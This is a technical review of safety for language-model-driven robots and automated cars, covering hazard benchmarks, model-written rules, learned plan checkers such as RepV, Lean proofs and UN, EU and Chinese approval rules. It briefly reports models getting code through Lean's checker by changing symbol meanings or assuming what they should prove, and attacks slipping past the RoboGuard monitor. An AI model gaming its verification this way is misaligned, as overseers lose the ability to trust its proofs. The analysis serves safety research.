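Benchmarks for *semantic safety*, which means avoiding dangers that depend on what objects are and how people use them, mostly test whether models detect hazards and respond to them. SafeAgentBench (2024) has 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10 per cent of the explicitly hazardous tasks. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the worst agent carried out 69 per cent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions. An agent that neither refuses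 a hazardous task nor completes it has tried and failed, so a more skilful planner with the same level of caution would do more damage.

But the robot should move the soup to a china bowl first rather than refuse the task. IS-Bench, from 2025, tests this kind of behaviour in 161 household scenes by checking whether the agent removes a danger before the step that would trigger it. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

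These scores are old for this field, and current models probably notice more hazards. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark from October, suggests that noticing hazards is no longer the main difficulty. It sets many-step household tasks in scenes that each contain several hazards. Models that were good at recognising whether a single action was hazardous did not always produce safe long plans. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also finds that, among robots that plan from images, better planners are not reliably safer.

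There is better evidence that models can write useful general rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) has models write rules from examples of undesirable situations instead of starting with abstract laws. A model then looks for a situation where a rule fails and rewrites the rule to cover it. These amendments could bring both machine-written and human-written rules closer to people's judgements in ASIMOV, the benchmark the paper introduces.

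The second version of that benchmark, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), draws on real injury reports from a public source that supplies about 500,000 a year. This is a sensible way to find hazards that engineers might not think of, but it will miss injuries that only robots cause, because few robots have worked in homes long enough to appear in the reports.

Language models can also detect what a plan lacks. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to check household plans for missing, misplaced or repeated steps. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea never adds a tea bag, and the model inserts the missing step. But the model is typically given only about five actions on either side of the one being checked, so it could miss that a robot turns on a hob at step 2 and leaves the house at step 30 without turning it off.

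Taheri and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against relying on rules written by a model. In the request about the oven, RoboGuard's language model wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids turning the oven *off*. The checker enforced this formula correctly and so approved the dangerous plan. In their experiments, every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because of a faulty formula of this kind. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer but small model, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.7 to 10 per cent.

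RuleGraph also has a language model write its rules, based on six general principles, and nothing harmful got through. Unlike RoboGuard, it writes the rules in plain language and checks the goal, the rules and the plan at several points. So a model can supply missing rules well enough to be useful, but a robot should not act on a single model's unchecked rules.

SafeGate's division of labour seems the most sensible of those tested. The language model suggests hazards, which it does well, and people write the conditions that prevent them. One weakness is that SafeGate relies on the user to help write a template for a new hazard. A user who wants the robot to heat soup is unlikely to know how to write a safety specification, and has a reason to approve whatever lets the robot continue. A manufacturer could instead send new hazards to its own engineers and have the robot decline the task until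 they reply.

Another remedy is to list what is allowed. A rule that the microwave may run only with approved containers inside, G(microwave_on → contents_approved), excludes steel bowls, foil, sealed jars and things nobody has thought of. The robot will also refuse some china bowls that are safe. In a kitchen this is a minor inconvenience, because the owner can approve a bowl once and the robot can store the approval.

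A planner trained on checked plans can still miss hazards that the written rules do not name. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small models that can run on a robot's own computer. They added a constraint to each training problem and kept the problem only if the constraint ruled out the original plan but left another possible. The models solved between 70.5 and 76 per cent of test problems with the same types of constraint. The researchers note that the constraints may not cover every real hazard.

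### EU rules for machines that change themselves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which applies from January 2027, covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It requires an outside assessment for six higher-risk categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. One category is safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Another is machines with such a system built in, though the assessor has to examine only that system. Manufacturers can assess most other machines themselves.

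Whether the requirement applies depends on what the learning system is for. If a warehouse robot has a language-model planner but relies on conventional sensors and brakes to protect people, the planner is probably not a safety component. If the manufacturer relies on a guard like SafeGate to prevent injuries, the guard performs a safety function, and a version that learns during use would need an outside assessment. It is less clear whether the requirement applies if the model's weights stay fixed but its instructions change, as in VASO, because a rewritten skill can change what the robot does as much as new weights can.

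The regulation also sets design requirements, whose text Certifico reproduces. Four of them matter most for a robot that plans for itself:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as a result of the machine's intended evolution.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
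- Where relevant, the machine has to tell its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why.

This is more permissive than the UN driving rules, which ban self-modifying AI. It also requires the manufacturer to predict how the machine's behaviour might change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a suitable test. An agent first gathers experience from 269 harmless tasks in SafeAgentBench, and the researchers then measure how it handles 269 hazardous ones. The agent could become less cautious during the first stage because nothing went wrong.

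The second requirement may be the hardest for a general-purpose robot. A robot sold to move boxes between shelves has a defined task whose limits a checker can enforce, but one sold to do whatever people ask has no limits until the manufacturer sets some, for example by leaving out the skill that switches on appliances. Without that skill, the robot could still put a steel bowl in a microwave, but a person would have to turn the microwave on.

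## Learned checkers and probabilistic guarantees

No one has written formulas that cover every kitchen, so several of the household systems use a language model for part of the checking. Such a checker can be wrong about a plan even when the rule is clear, the facts are true and the robot follows the plan exactly. The fifth condition, that the checker's verdict is correct, is therefore hardest to meet for checkers trained on examples.

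| Checker | How it reaches a verdict | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model checker | Searches every run of a model for one that breaks a formula | The search program, and the translation of the plan into a model |
| Language model | Reads the plan and the rule in plain English and answers yes or no | The language model's reasoning about this plan |
| Learned classifier | Compares the plan with examples whose correct answers are known | The answers attached to the examples, and the new plan's likeness to them |

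When a language model translates plans for a model checker, the translation is usually the less reliable step. In the test by Ramani and colleagues, GPT-5 judged plans more accurately when asked directly than when it translated them for the model checker NuSMV. Most of the extra errors with NuSMV were rejections of valid plans. The two methods were close on the most dangerous kind of error, which is passing an invalid plan. Of the plans that passed, about 0.6 per cent were invalid with NuSMV and 0.35 per cent without it. The older GPT-4o translated so badly that its verdicts were right only 52 per cent of the time with NuSMV, compared with 80 per cent when it judged the plans directly.

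Checkers with fixed rules also tend to miss whole types of fault. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a rule engine on records of AI agents' work that contained six types of fault. The engine caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. A rule added later caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that had passed another check.

### Language models as judges

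GPT-5 did well on Ramani and colleagues' puzzles partly because the text contained all the relevant information. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the harder task of judging whether simulated household robots had acted safely. It labelled 95 per cent of the safe runs correctly but failed to identify the danger in nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe ones, including runs in which it noticed a danger but named the wrong one.

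In one of their examples, a metal object was already in the microwave when the robot came to heat some food. The robot's planner, also Claude Opus 4.7, revised its plan three times using the judge's feedback but never removed the object. When it was given counterexamples from temporal formulas instead, it removed the object on the second round. Using the same model as planner and judge may be part of the problem, since Dantas and colleagues warn that a model that writes unsafe plans can also justify them. The formula checks can also miss a violation, because they cover only the runs that the researchers sampled.

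Language models also have trouble tracking events over time. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested models on generated logs of unrelated events, such as a red oval next to a deer, by asking whether one event had followed another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances did little better than guessing. The best models handled this simple pattern across gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell in the same way on more complex patterns. It also fell when they had to check more rules at once. Newer models can probably handle longer logs, but a robot that works all day produces very long ones.

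The researchers' remedy is to divide the work. A language model decides only which facts are true at each step, and an ordinary program keeps track of the rule. Take the rule that whenever the hob is on, it must eventually be off:

G(hob_on → F hob_off)

When the hob comes on, the program adds F hob_off to its list of open duties. It removes that duty when the hob goes off, however many steps later. Even small language models used this way matched or beat the largest ones judging alone. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the program's verdicts are correct if the facts are correct, so the method depends mainly on getting the facts right.

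### How RepV works

Dividing the work still requires a formula. RepV, by Yang and colleagues, is meant for rules that exist only in plain English. It uses a model checker during training, and then checks new plans as follows:

1. A language model reads the plan and the rule, answers whether the plan complies, and explains why.
2. An encoder turns the plan and the explanation into 1,536 numbers. A small neural network reduces these to ten, which define a point in a ten-dimensional space.
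3. A flat boundary divides this space in two. On one side, RepV predicts that the language model's answer agrees with what a model checker would find. On the other, it predicts disagreement.
4. RepV keeps the answer if it predicts agreement and reverses it if not.

This agreement is what the paper calls "safe".

The researchers used a language model to write 400 driving programs for training and paired each program with one of 15 rules. NuSMV determined the correct answer for each pair from a handwritten formula. They prepared another 400 plans in the same way for calibration. The 15 rules represent only five formulas, each worded in three ways. For example, "Let pedestrians pass first" has the same formula as "Give the right of way to all pedestrians."

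The test used 40 plans and five rules in each of four settings, or 200 verdicts per setting. RepV agreed with the model checker at least 95 per cent of the time in the driving simulator and on a wheeled ground robot that used the same commands. On a legged robot and a drone, it agreed about 90 per cent of the time. A score of 95 per cent on 200 verdicts has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The true margin is probably larger, because each plan accounts for five of the verdicts.

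RepV was up to 15 per cent more accurate than the alternatives. One alternative was a language model judging alone, but that model was the very small GPT-4.1-nano, while RepV used GPT-o1-mini. Part of the gain may therefore come from the choice of model.

In the simulator and on the ground robot, the test rules were new wordings of the same five formulas. Anyone who has those formulas can use the model checker directly, which takes less than 0.1 seconds per plan, compared with about 2.5 seconds for RepV. RepV is useful mainly for rules without a formula, so the results from the legged robot and the drone matter most.

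### Where a guarantee of 97 per cent comes from

RepV also gives each verdict a probability of being correct, which Yang and colleagues call a probabilistic guarantee. In their main example, the language model answered that a program for crossing an intersection broke a rule about avoiding pedestrians. RepV reversed this answer, with a guarantee of 97.1 per cent, and NuSMV confirmed that the program satisfied the formula.

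The calibration points form two groups, agreement and disagreement, each with a centre. Let d be the distance from the new point to the nearer centre. RepV takes all calibration points within d of that centre and calculates what share of them belong to that centre's group. By Bayes' theorem, this share is

1 − P(within d | other group) × P(other group) / P(within d)

Suppose that 320 of the 400 calibration points are in the agreement group and 80 in the disagreement group, and that the new point is nearer the disagreement centre. If 68 calibration points lie within d of that centre, and two of them belong to the agreement group, the guarantee is

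1 − (2/320 × 320/400) / (68/400) = 1 − 2/68 = 97.1 per cent

The new point lies at the edge of this region, so every point in the average is at least as close to the centre. Suppose 60 of the 68 points are much closer to the centre and all belong to the disagreement group. The two exceptions are then among the eight points near the edge, where the share is six out of eight, or 75 per cent. RepV would still report the share across all 68 points, which is 97.1 per cent.

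This may have happened in the published example. The new point was almost equally far from the two centres (1.10 and 1.25), where mistakes are most likely. Engineers could restrict the count to calibration points near the new one, but with 400 points in ten dimensions, there would often be too few nearby for a reliable estimate.

More data helps, but without further assumptions no method can turn a guarantee that holds on average into a useful one for each individual case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's response to a drug. The predictions can be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but wrong for everyone under 25. Earlier work had shown that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a 95 per cent chance of being right for each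 patient unless its ranges are uselessly wide.

Barber and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee also requires wide ranges. Guaranteeing 95 per cent for every possible group that includes at least a tenth of the patients requires ranges about as wide as guaranteeing 99.5 per cent overall. Calibrating separately for groups chosen in advance, such as the school buses whose signals were on, is more practical. For RepV, that could mean a separate calibration set for each rule.

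### From driving programs to a drone

The guarantee also assumes that new plans come from the same source as the calibration plans. This is reasonable for more driving programs by the same planner, but not for the legged robot and the drone, which have different commands and rules. For instance, the legged robot has to go around obstacles without stopping, whereas most of the driving rules require a stop.

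Yang and colleagues reply that points from the new robots form nearly the same pattern as those from driving, because the pattern reflects how the language model reasons rather than what the robot does. The 90 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar settings gives this some support. But the error rate was about twice as high as in driving, and a guarantee calibrated on driving would not reflect the increase. Researchers could test the guarantees directly by collecting all the drone verdicts with a guarantee of about 95 per cent and counting how many were right.

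One of the drone plans received guarantees above 95 per cent for rules on altitude and landing speed. Its code stops the drone whenever a function called *attitude_limit* returns "true", but according to the paper the function returns "true" when the drone is *within* the limit. If so, the drone would stop immediately and would obey the altitude rule only because it barely left the ground. The researchers did fly the plan, so the paper's description of the function is presumably wrong. Still, a checker that reads code has to get such details right, and examples about stop signs are unlikely to help it do so.

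Engineers could recalibrate RepV with a few hundred drone plans. The computation would take less than a second, but someone would first have to write formulas for drones so that a model checker could label the plans. RepV was supposed to avoid that work. The effort could still be worthwhile if people then phrase the same rules in many different ways.

### Ten thousand plans

Suppose a planner produces 10,000 plans, 2 per cent of which break a rule, and a learned checker correctly classifies 95 per cent of the violating plans and 95 per cent of the compliant ones. The checker would miss 10 of the 200 violating plans and wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 compliant ones.

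| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating plans | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Compliant plans | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All plans | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The checker misses ten violations, and only 28 per cent of the 680 plans it flags are real violations. Most flags are false because the checker wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant plans, which far outnumber violations. It is still useful, because one plan in 50 breaks a rule before the check, compared with about one in 930 of the plans that pass.

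A checker can be much worse than its overall accuracy suggests. The next table applies the error rates of the judge in *SENTINEL* to the same 10,000 plans and adds a checker that approves every plan.

| Checker | Overall accuracy | Violations that pass | Flags that are real violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds of plan | 95% | 10 | 28% |
| Right on 95% of compliant and 17% of violating plans | 93% | 166 | 6% |
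| Approves every plan | 98% | 200 | No flags |

The useless checker has the highest accuracy. A buyer therefore needs both error rates, and RepV's published scores combine them.

The share of violating plans also varies greatly. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on a safety benchmark, and the best planner among them produced dangerous plans for 28.3 per cent of the tasks. At that rate, 88 per cent of the flags in the first table would be correct, but about 140 dangerous plans would go unflagged. If only one plan in 1,000 broke a rule, about 2 per cent of the flags would be correct, and people reviewing them might stop taking them seriously.

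A company could send the flagged plans to a slower but more reliable check, such as a person or a model checker with a handwritten formula. That would clear most of the 490 false alarms but would not catch the ten violations that the first checker passed. To find those, the company would need to run every plan through a second checker that makes different mistakes from the first.

For now, RepV seems best used to help train planners, because errors in its verdicts do less damage there. A few wrong examples may make the training slightly worse, but no robot acts directly on them. Yang and colleagues trained a planner on 150 examples with a guarantee of at least 80 per cent, and its plans complied with the rules 10 to 20 per cent more often than those of planners trained in the usual ways.

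### Proofs written by an AI system

A language model can also write a proof that a plan or planner has some property, and a simple program can check the proof. Finding a proof may take many attempts, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language also used for mathematical proofs, a small program called the *kernel* does this. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs.

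*Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (March 2026) found that leading models struggled to write valid proofs about robots' path-planning methods unless researchers supplied intermediate results. By September, Stein, Jain and colleagues had used GPT-5.6-Sol to write planning programs in Lean, along with proofs that the programs always work (*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, 2026). The tasks differ, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress, but the second shows that such proofs are now practical for some planners.

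Each program solves a family of planning problems. In one family, a man walks from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way, and must tighten every loose nut at the gate. Each spanner works only once. The proof must show that, for every valid problem in the family, the program's plan contains only possible actions and reaches the goal. The model started from written strategies from earlier work. It succeeded for 12 of 13 families, taking 9 to 54 minutes for each. For the remaining family, its program solved all the test problems, but it found no proof.

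Such a proof weakens the case for checking each plan separately, because it covers every new plan. But Stein and colleagues proved only that the plans work, which doesn't guarantee that they obey outside rules. To cover a rule such as "never carry more than one spanner", somebody would have to add it to the theorem, and the program might need a different strategy.

People still have to trust the description of the actions, its conversion into Lean, and the definition of a valid problem. If that definition contradicted itself, no problem would be valid, and any program could be proved correct. Language models also sometimes get code through Lean without proving the intended theorem, for example by changing the meaning of a symbol or assuming what they should prove. Stein and colleagues therefore reject custom notation, confirm that the theorem is exactly as specified, look for unapproved assumptions,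 and recheck the finished file from scratch.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, use a similar method for controllers, the programs that steer a machine from moment to moment. A language model proposes a controller and a *barrier function* B, which is positive inside an imaginary fence, zero on it and negative outside. In one example, two numbers x and y describe the machine's state, and B = 1 − x² − y², so the fence is a circle of radius 1. The machine starts within 0.6 of the centre, and every unsafe state is at least 1.8 away. Four facts together show that it can never become unsafe:

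- The controller's commands stay within the permitted range.
- Every starting state is inside the fence.
- Every unsafe state is outside the fence.
- Wherever the machine reaches the fence, B is increasing, which means the machine is moving back inside.

Automatic solvers, which search for numbers that would make a statement false, confirmed the first three facts. The fourth involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a Lean proof that B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the fence, which the kernel accepted on the third attempt.

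The system verified solutions to 81 of 105 such problems, compared with 63 when the language model had only one attempt and no feedback. The 81 solutions required 296 facts, of which solvers confirmed 253 and Lean 43. Most of the evidence therefore depends on the solvers, which are much larger programs than Lean's kernel and can have faults. An authority could require Lean proofs for every fact, but when Cao and colleagues tried this, Lean alone verified only 64 of the 81 solutions in the time allowed.

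The proofs apply to the equations that describe how the machine moves. In the example, B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 on the fence, which leaves some room for error in those equations. If a strong wind or a worn motor reduced that rate by more than 0.3, the machine could cross the fence even though the proof is correct.

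## How much evidence approval requires

A driverless car makes several new plans every second, too many for an authority to read. The authority instead has to decide once whether the system that makes the plans is good enough, and later check whether that decision was right. Authorities approve headlights using a fixed list of tests, but an automated driver that handles every scene on such a list may fail in a new one, and its manufacturer can tune it to the list. Regulators therefore increasingly ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

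### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case begins with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For example, evidence can't settle the claim "the vehicle yields at junctions" because it doesn't specify which junctions, how often or what yielding means. A usable version might be "When the vehicle has to give way at a junction in its operating domain, it fails to do so less than once in 10,000 times." The manufacturer could define a failure as forcing somebody with right of way to swerve or to brake harder than 2 m/s².

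| Smaller claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The formula for yielding matches the traffic law | Lawyers' review, including borderline scenes | Nobody included the local rule on trams |
| The sensors detect approaching traffic early enough | Recordings in which people have marked every vehicle | All the recordings come from daytime |
| The car never starts a plan that breaks the formula | A proof for the plan checker, and simulation | The simulated cyclists never ride on the pavement |
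| The brakes and steering carry out the plan | Track tests on wet and dry roads | The test cars had new tyres |
| The car copes when something blocks its view | Track tests with a vehicle hidden behind a lorry | The hidden vehicle always came at the same speed |

If a self-driving car takes six seconds to cross a road, a vehicle approaching at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, so the car's sensors have to detect it from at least that far away. If the software misses none of 3,000 recorded approaches in testing, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. That is not enough for a target of one in 10,000. To meet that target, the manufacturer can test the software on ten times as many recordings, again with no misses, or argue that a second kind of sensor catches what the first one misses.

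Recordings made only in daytime support the claim only for daytime, so the manufacturer has to record at night too or restrict the operating domain to daylight. A plan checker with a flawless proof would settle only the third row.

### The UN regulations

A UN forum adopted the global driving rules on 24 June 2026 as two matching texts. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but provides no mutual recognition of approvals.

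No. 185 should take effect around 30 January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation takes effect when that period ends unless more than a fifth of them do. The agreement had 62 parties in June, so 13 would have to object, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. A UN official quoted by The Korea Herald also expected January 2027. UN News gave "roughly one month", which is too short.

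Under the 1998 agreement, the vote established the global regulation at once, but it binds no country until that country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start that process, and to give its reasons in writing if it decides it cannot adopt the text. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own rules. The UN text is neither specific nor objective, but federal standards must by law be both, and American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against those standards.

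Under the UN rules, a manufacturer has to run a safety management system that covers the vehicle from development to the end of its service, with regular internal and external audits. It also has to submit its safety case and test results and show that its simulations are credible. The authority examines this evidence and may demand further tests.

As Sidley points out, the rules set no numerical threshold for performance. They require, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this is a requirement no manufacturer could guarantee to meet. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, makes the requirement more practical. If the system helps to cause a crash during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and show before approval that it has dealt with the problem.

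The overall standard in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* is a competent and careful human driver. The document describes this as a general concept that manufacturers may apply in different ways, as long as they explain how. No method is presumed to be better than the others.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, an older regulation on automated lane keeping, an automated car should avoid any collision that a model of a careful driver could have avoided. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in dangerously and a further 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². At 60 km/h, this driver covers 19 metres before braking and 18 metres while braking, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force. This standard is easy to test but covers only emergencies. A careful driver also slows down beside a playground before any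 child appears, which a reaction time cannot represent.

### Traffic rules and exceptions

Manufacturers also have to show that their cars comply with traffic rules. The UN texts don't specify what each rule requires of a car, so others have to work that out, as China has done with its 398 test criteria. For one part of the guidance, the European Commission proposed four measures of how thoroughly a manufacturer has tested: compliance with the rules of the road, the operating environment, the driving skills involved and the types of scenario. The Commission said that none of the four is enough alone.

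Some of the UN requirements can conflict with ordinary traffic rules. The system needs a strategy for responding to police officers and other road-safety agents, who may tell it to pull over, avoid a road or move out of the way. It also must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. The guidance has to define "unreasonably", because other drivers adjust their speed whenever a car joins a motorway. Under a British proposal, this adjustment is normal interaction.

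A car that obeys the solid line and waits behind a broken-down lorry could therefore be disrupting traffic. Vehicle approval doesn't determine whether the car may cross the line. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles leaves member states free to regulate how they behave in traffic, so in the EU an exception would have to come from national traffic law. The manufacturer can use the safety case to show the authority which duty its car prioritises.

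### The EU's number and its parking tests

Under the EU's regulation, a risk is "unreasonable" if it is higher than with a human-driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A note in the regulation's second annex gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, based on European accident data. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

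This comparison is more lenient than the UN standard because accident data include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If those drivers did 0.5% of the driving but caused half of all deaths, the other drivers would cause deaths at about half the average rate. A system that matched the average would then cause deaths about twice as often as sober, attentive drivers.

Until this year, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each driverless type per year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) was a step toward lifting that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must pass tests chosen for the places where it will operate.

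In one test, which is directly relevant to the junction claim, a second vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the automated car, and the automated car has to respect the right of way. In another, testers place an object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just after the start of a ramp. The car has to stop and then continue once the object is gone.

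The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, but the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in these tests. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. A system that could not detect a crawling toddler might therefore pass with a larger dummy. An authority can prevent this by requiring additional scenarios, and it should ask why the manufacturer chose that size.

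### What the numbers count

Other safety standards also set very small limits. The last column below applies each limit to the same amount of use, a fleet of 3,000 machines running 10 hours a day for a year, or about 11 million hours.

| Standard | Limit per hour | What it counts | Events a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes (AMC 25.1309) | 10⁻⁹ | Each failure condition that would probably destroy the aircraft | 0.01 per condition |
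| Machinery (ISO 13849-1, performance level d) | 10⁻⁶ | Dangerous failures of one safety function, such as a protective stop | 11 per function |
| Car electronics (ISO 26262, highest level) | 10⁻⁸ | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal | 0.1 per goal |
| Driverless vehicles (EU regulation of 2022) | 10⁻⁷ | Deaths | 1.1 |
| Medical devices (ISO 14971) | None | The manufacturer sets its own criteria | – |

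The table's figure for factory robots is for failed protective stops, which hurt somebody only if a person is in the way at that moment. The EU's figure for driverless cars is for deaths, so the table does not show that factory robots are ten times as deadly.

The aviation number started as a target for whole aircraft. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. They assumed about 100 conditions that could destroy an aircraft and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

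The first three limits apply mainly to parts that break, and none of them covers a planner that makes a bad decision. A car with perfect hardware could meet the limit for its electronics and still fail to meet the EU's because its planner misjudges gaps at junctions. Aviation authorities require a stricter development process for software the more dangerous a mistake in it would be, but they don't assign the mistake a probability. The original edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, required manufacturers classifying how dangerous their software was to assume a 100 per cent probability that it would fail.

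### Thirty million hours

The EU's number is the hardest of these to demonstrate by driving. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, a manufacturer needs enough driving for this chance to fall to 5 per cent. That happens at T = 3/λ. For λ = 10⁻⁷, it is 30 million hours without a fatal crash. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving 10 hours a day would need 1,000 days, and longer if a fatal crash occurred:

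| Fatal crashes during the test | Hours needed | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 1,000 |
| 1 | 47 million | 1,580 |
| 2 | 63 million | 2,100 |

Cars safer than the target would often fail this test. A car twice as safe would have an average of 1.5 fatal crashes in 30 million hours and only a 22 per cent chance of having none. Even a car ten times as safe would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one. The same fleet would need about 274 years to show that it met the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹.

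The software would also have to stay the same for those 1,000 days. Waymo's school-bus problem in 2025 began with a single update, after its cars had been driving for years. Three years of driving with an old version is evidence about a new one only if somebody can show that the changes don't affect safety. The test would also put 3,000 vehicles on public roads before anyone had shown they were safe.

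More frequent events take much less driving to test. If each car in the fleet has to give way 20 times an hour, the fleet does so 60,000 times an hour. To support a claim that it fails less than once in 10,000 times, engineers need 30,000 cases without a failure, which the fleet can collect in half an hour. They would want to spread those cases over different towns, seasons and times of day, but measuring compliance with traffic rules still takes far less driving than measuring the death rate.

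Failures can be counted only if someone notices them, and a car that never detected another vehicle will not record that it should have given way. Fewer violations also may not mean proportionally fewer deaths. Among human drivers, the ratio of minor to fatal crashes is fairly steady, but an automated driver could avoid nearly all minor crashes and still, very rarely, fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

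### Combining weaker evidence

Regulators combine several kinds of evidence because each covers something the others miss. A proof covers every case in its model, including those that no test would reach. Simulation can put a car through millions of dangerous junctions without endangering anyone, but the results are useful only if the simulated traffic is realistic. Track tests show whether the real car brakes and steers like the simulated one. Driving on real roads exposes the car to situations that nobody thought to put in the model.

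An argument that joins them can support a much lower rate than any one test could. Suppose a crash at a junction requires three things to go wrong. The main software misses an approaching vehicle one time in 1,000, a separate monitor with its own radar misses it one time in 1,000, and the other driver fails to avoid the crash one time in ten. If these are independent, the combined rate is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million

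Testing that rate directly would take 30 million encounters, while testing each detector takes only about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors fail independently, and, as with two sensors watching the same school bus, they may not. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 happens in spray so heavy that neither detector works. Those encounters alone would lead to one crash per 100,000 encounters, a hundred times the calculated rate. The 3,000 tests of each detector would probably include no such spray, so they would miss the problem. A reviewer of this part of a safety case should therefore spend more time on what could make both detectors fail at once than on the multiplication.

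### After the approval

No evidence available before approval can establish the rarest failures, so approval depends on what happens afterwards. Under the UN rules, manufacturers must investigate and report safety-relevant events and use what they learn to improve the system. Each vehicle must store data about its automated driving in a form investigators can retrieve. A proposed amendment from May, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified camera images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after an event. If a car fails to detect another vehicle at a junction, that should be long enough to show whether the other vehicle was visible before the car set off.

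Some dangerous events may still go unreported. Manufacturers have to report when a car needs to reach its fallback state and cannot. But according to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering organisation SAE noted during drafting that this requirement does not cover a car that stops in an unsafe place. A manufacturer could therefore have no duty to report a car that stopped on a level crossing, unless the event was reportable for another reason.

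California also relies on reports from outside the company. Under rules its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, police officers can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The department can then impose limits, for example on the roads or weather in which the cars may drive, without withdrawing the whole permit. The freeway ban on Waymo in November did not stop its service on city streets.

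A regulator will hesitate to act on a handful of violations if it can only approve or withdraw a permit. It can act earlier if it can bar the cars from a single type of road, and the company then loses only the part of its service that has gone wrong. The police notices also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the car detecting the violation, though officers will see only a small share of violations.

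China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026, which applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is more definite than the UN's approach about where cars should stop. If nobody takes over a Level 3 car when asked, the car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, and may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

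The UN rules will also change. A working group meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 to discuss topics including safety cases, the careful-driver standard and "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the deadline for final drafts of the next amendments. The rules still have some basic gaps. In May, experts postponed a decision on whether animals should count as road users, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)).

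### Manufacturers as authors of their own safety cases

Critics of safety cases usually object that the company seeking approval writes the argument for it. The company chooses the claims, the tests and often the definition of success, and its engineers look for evidence that the system is safe when they should look for evidence that it isn't.

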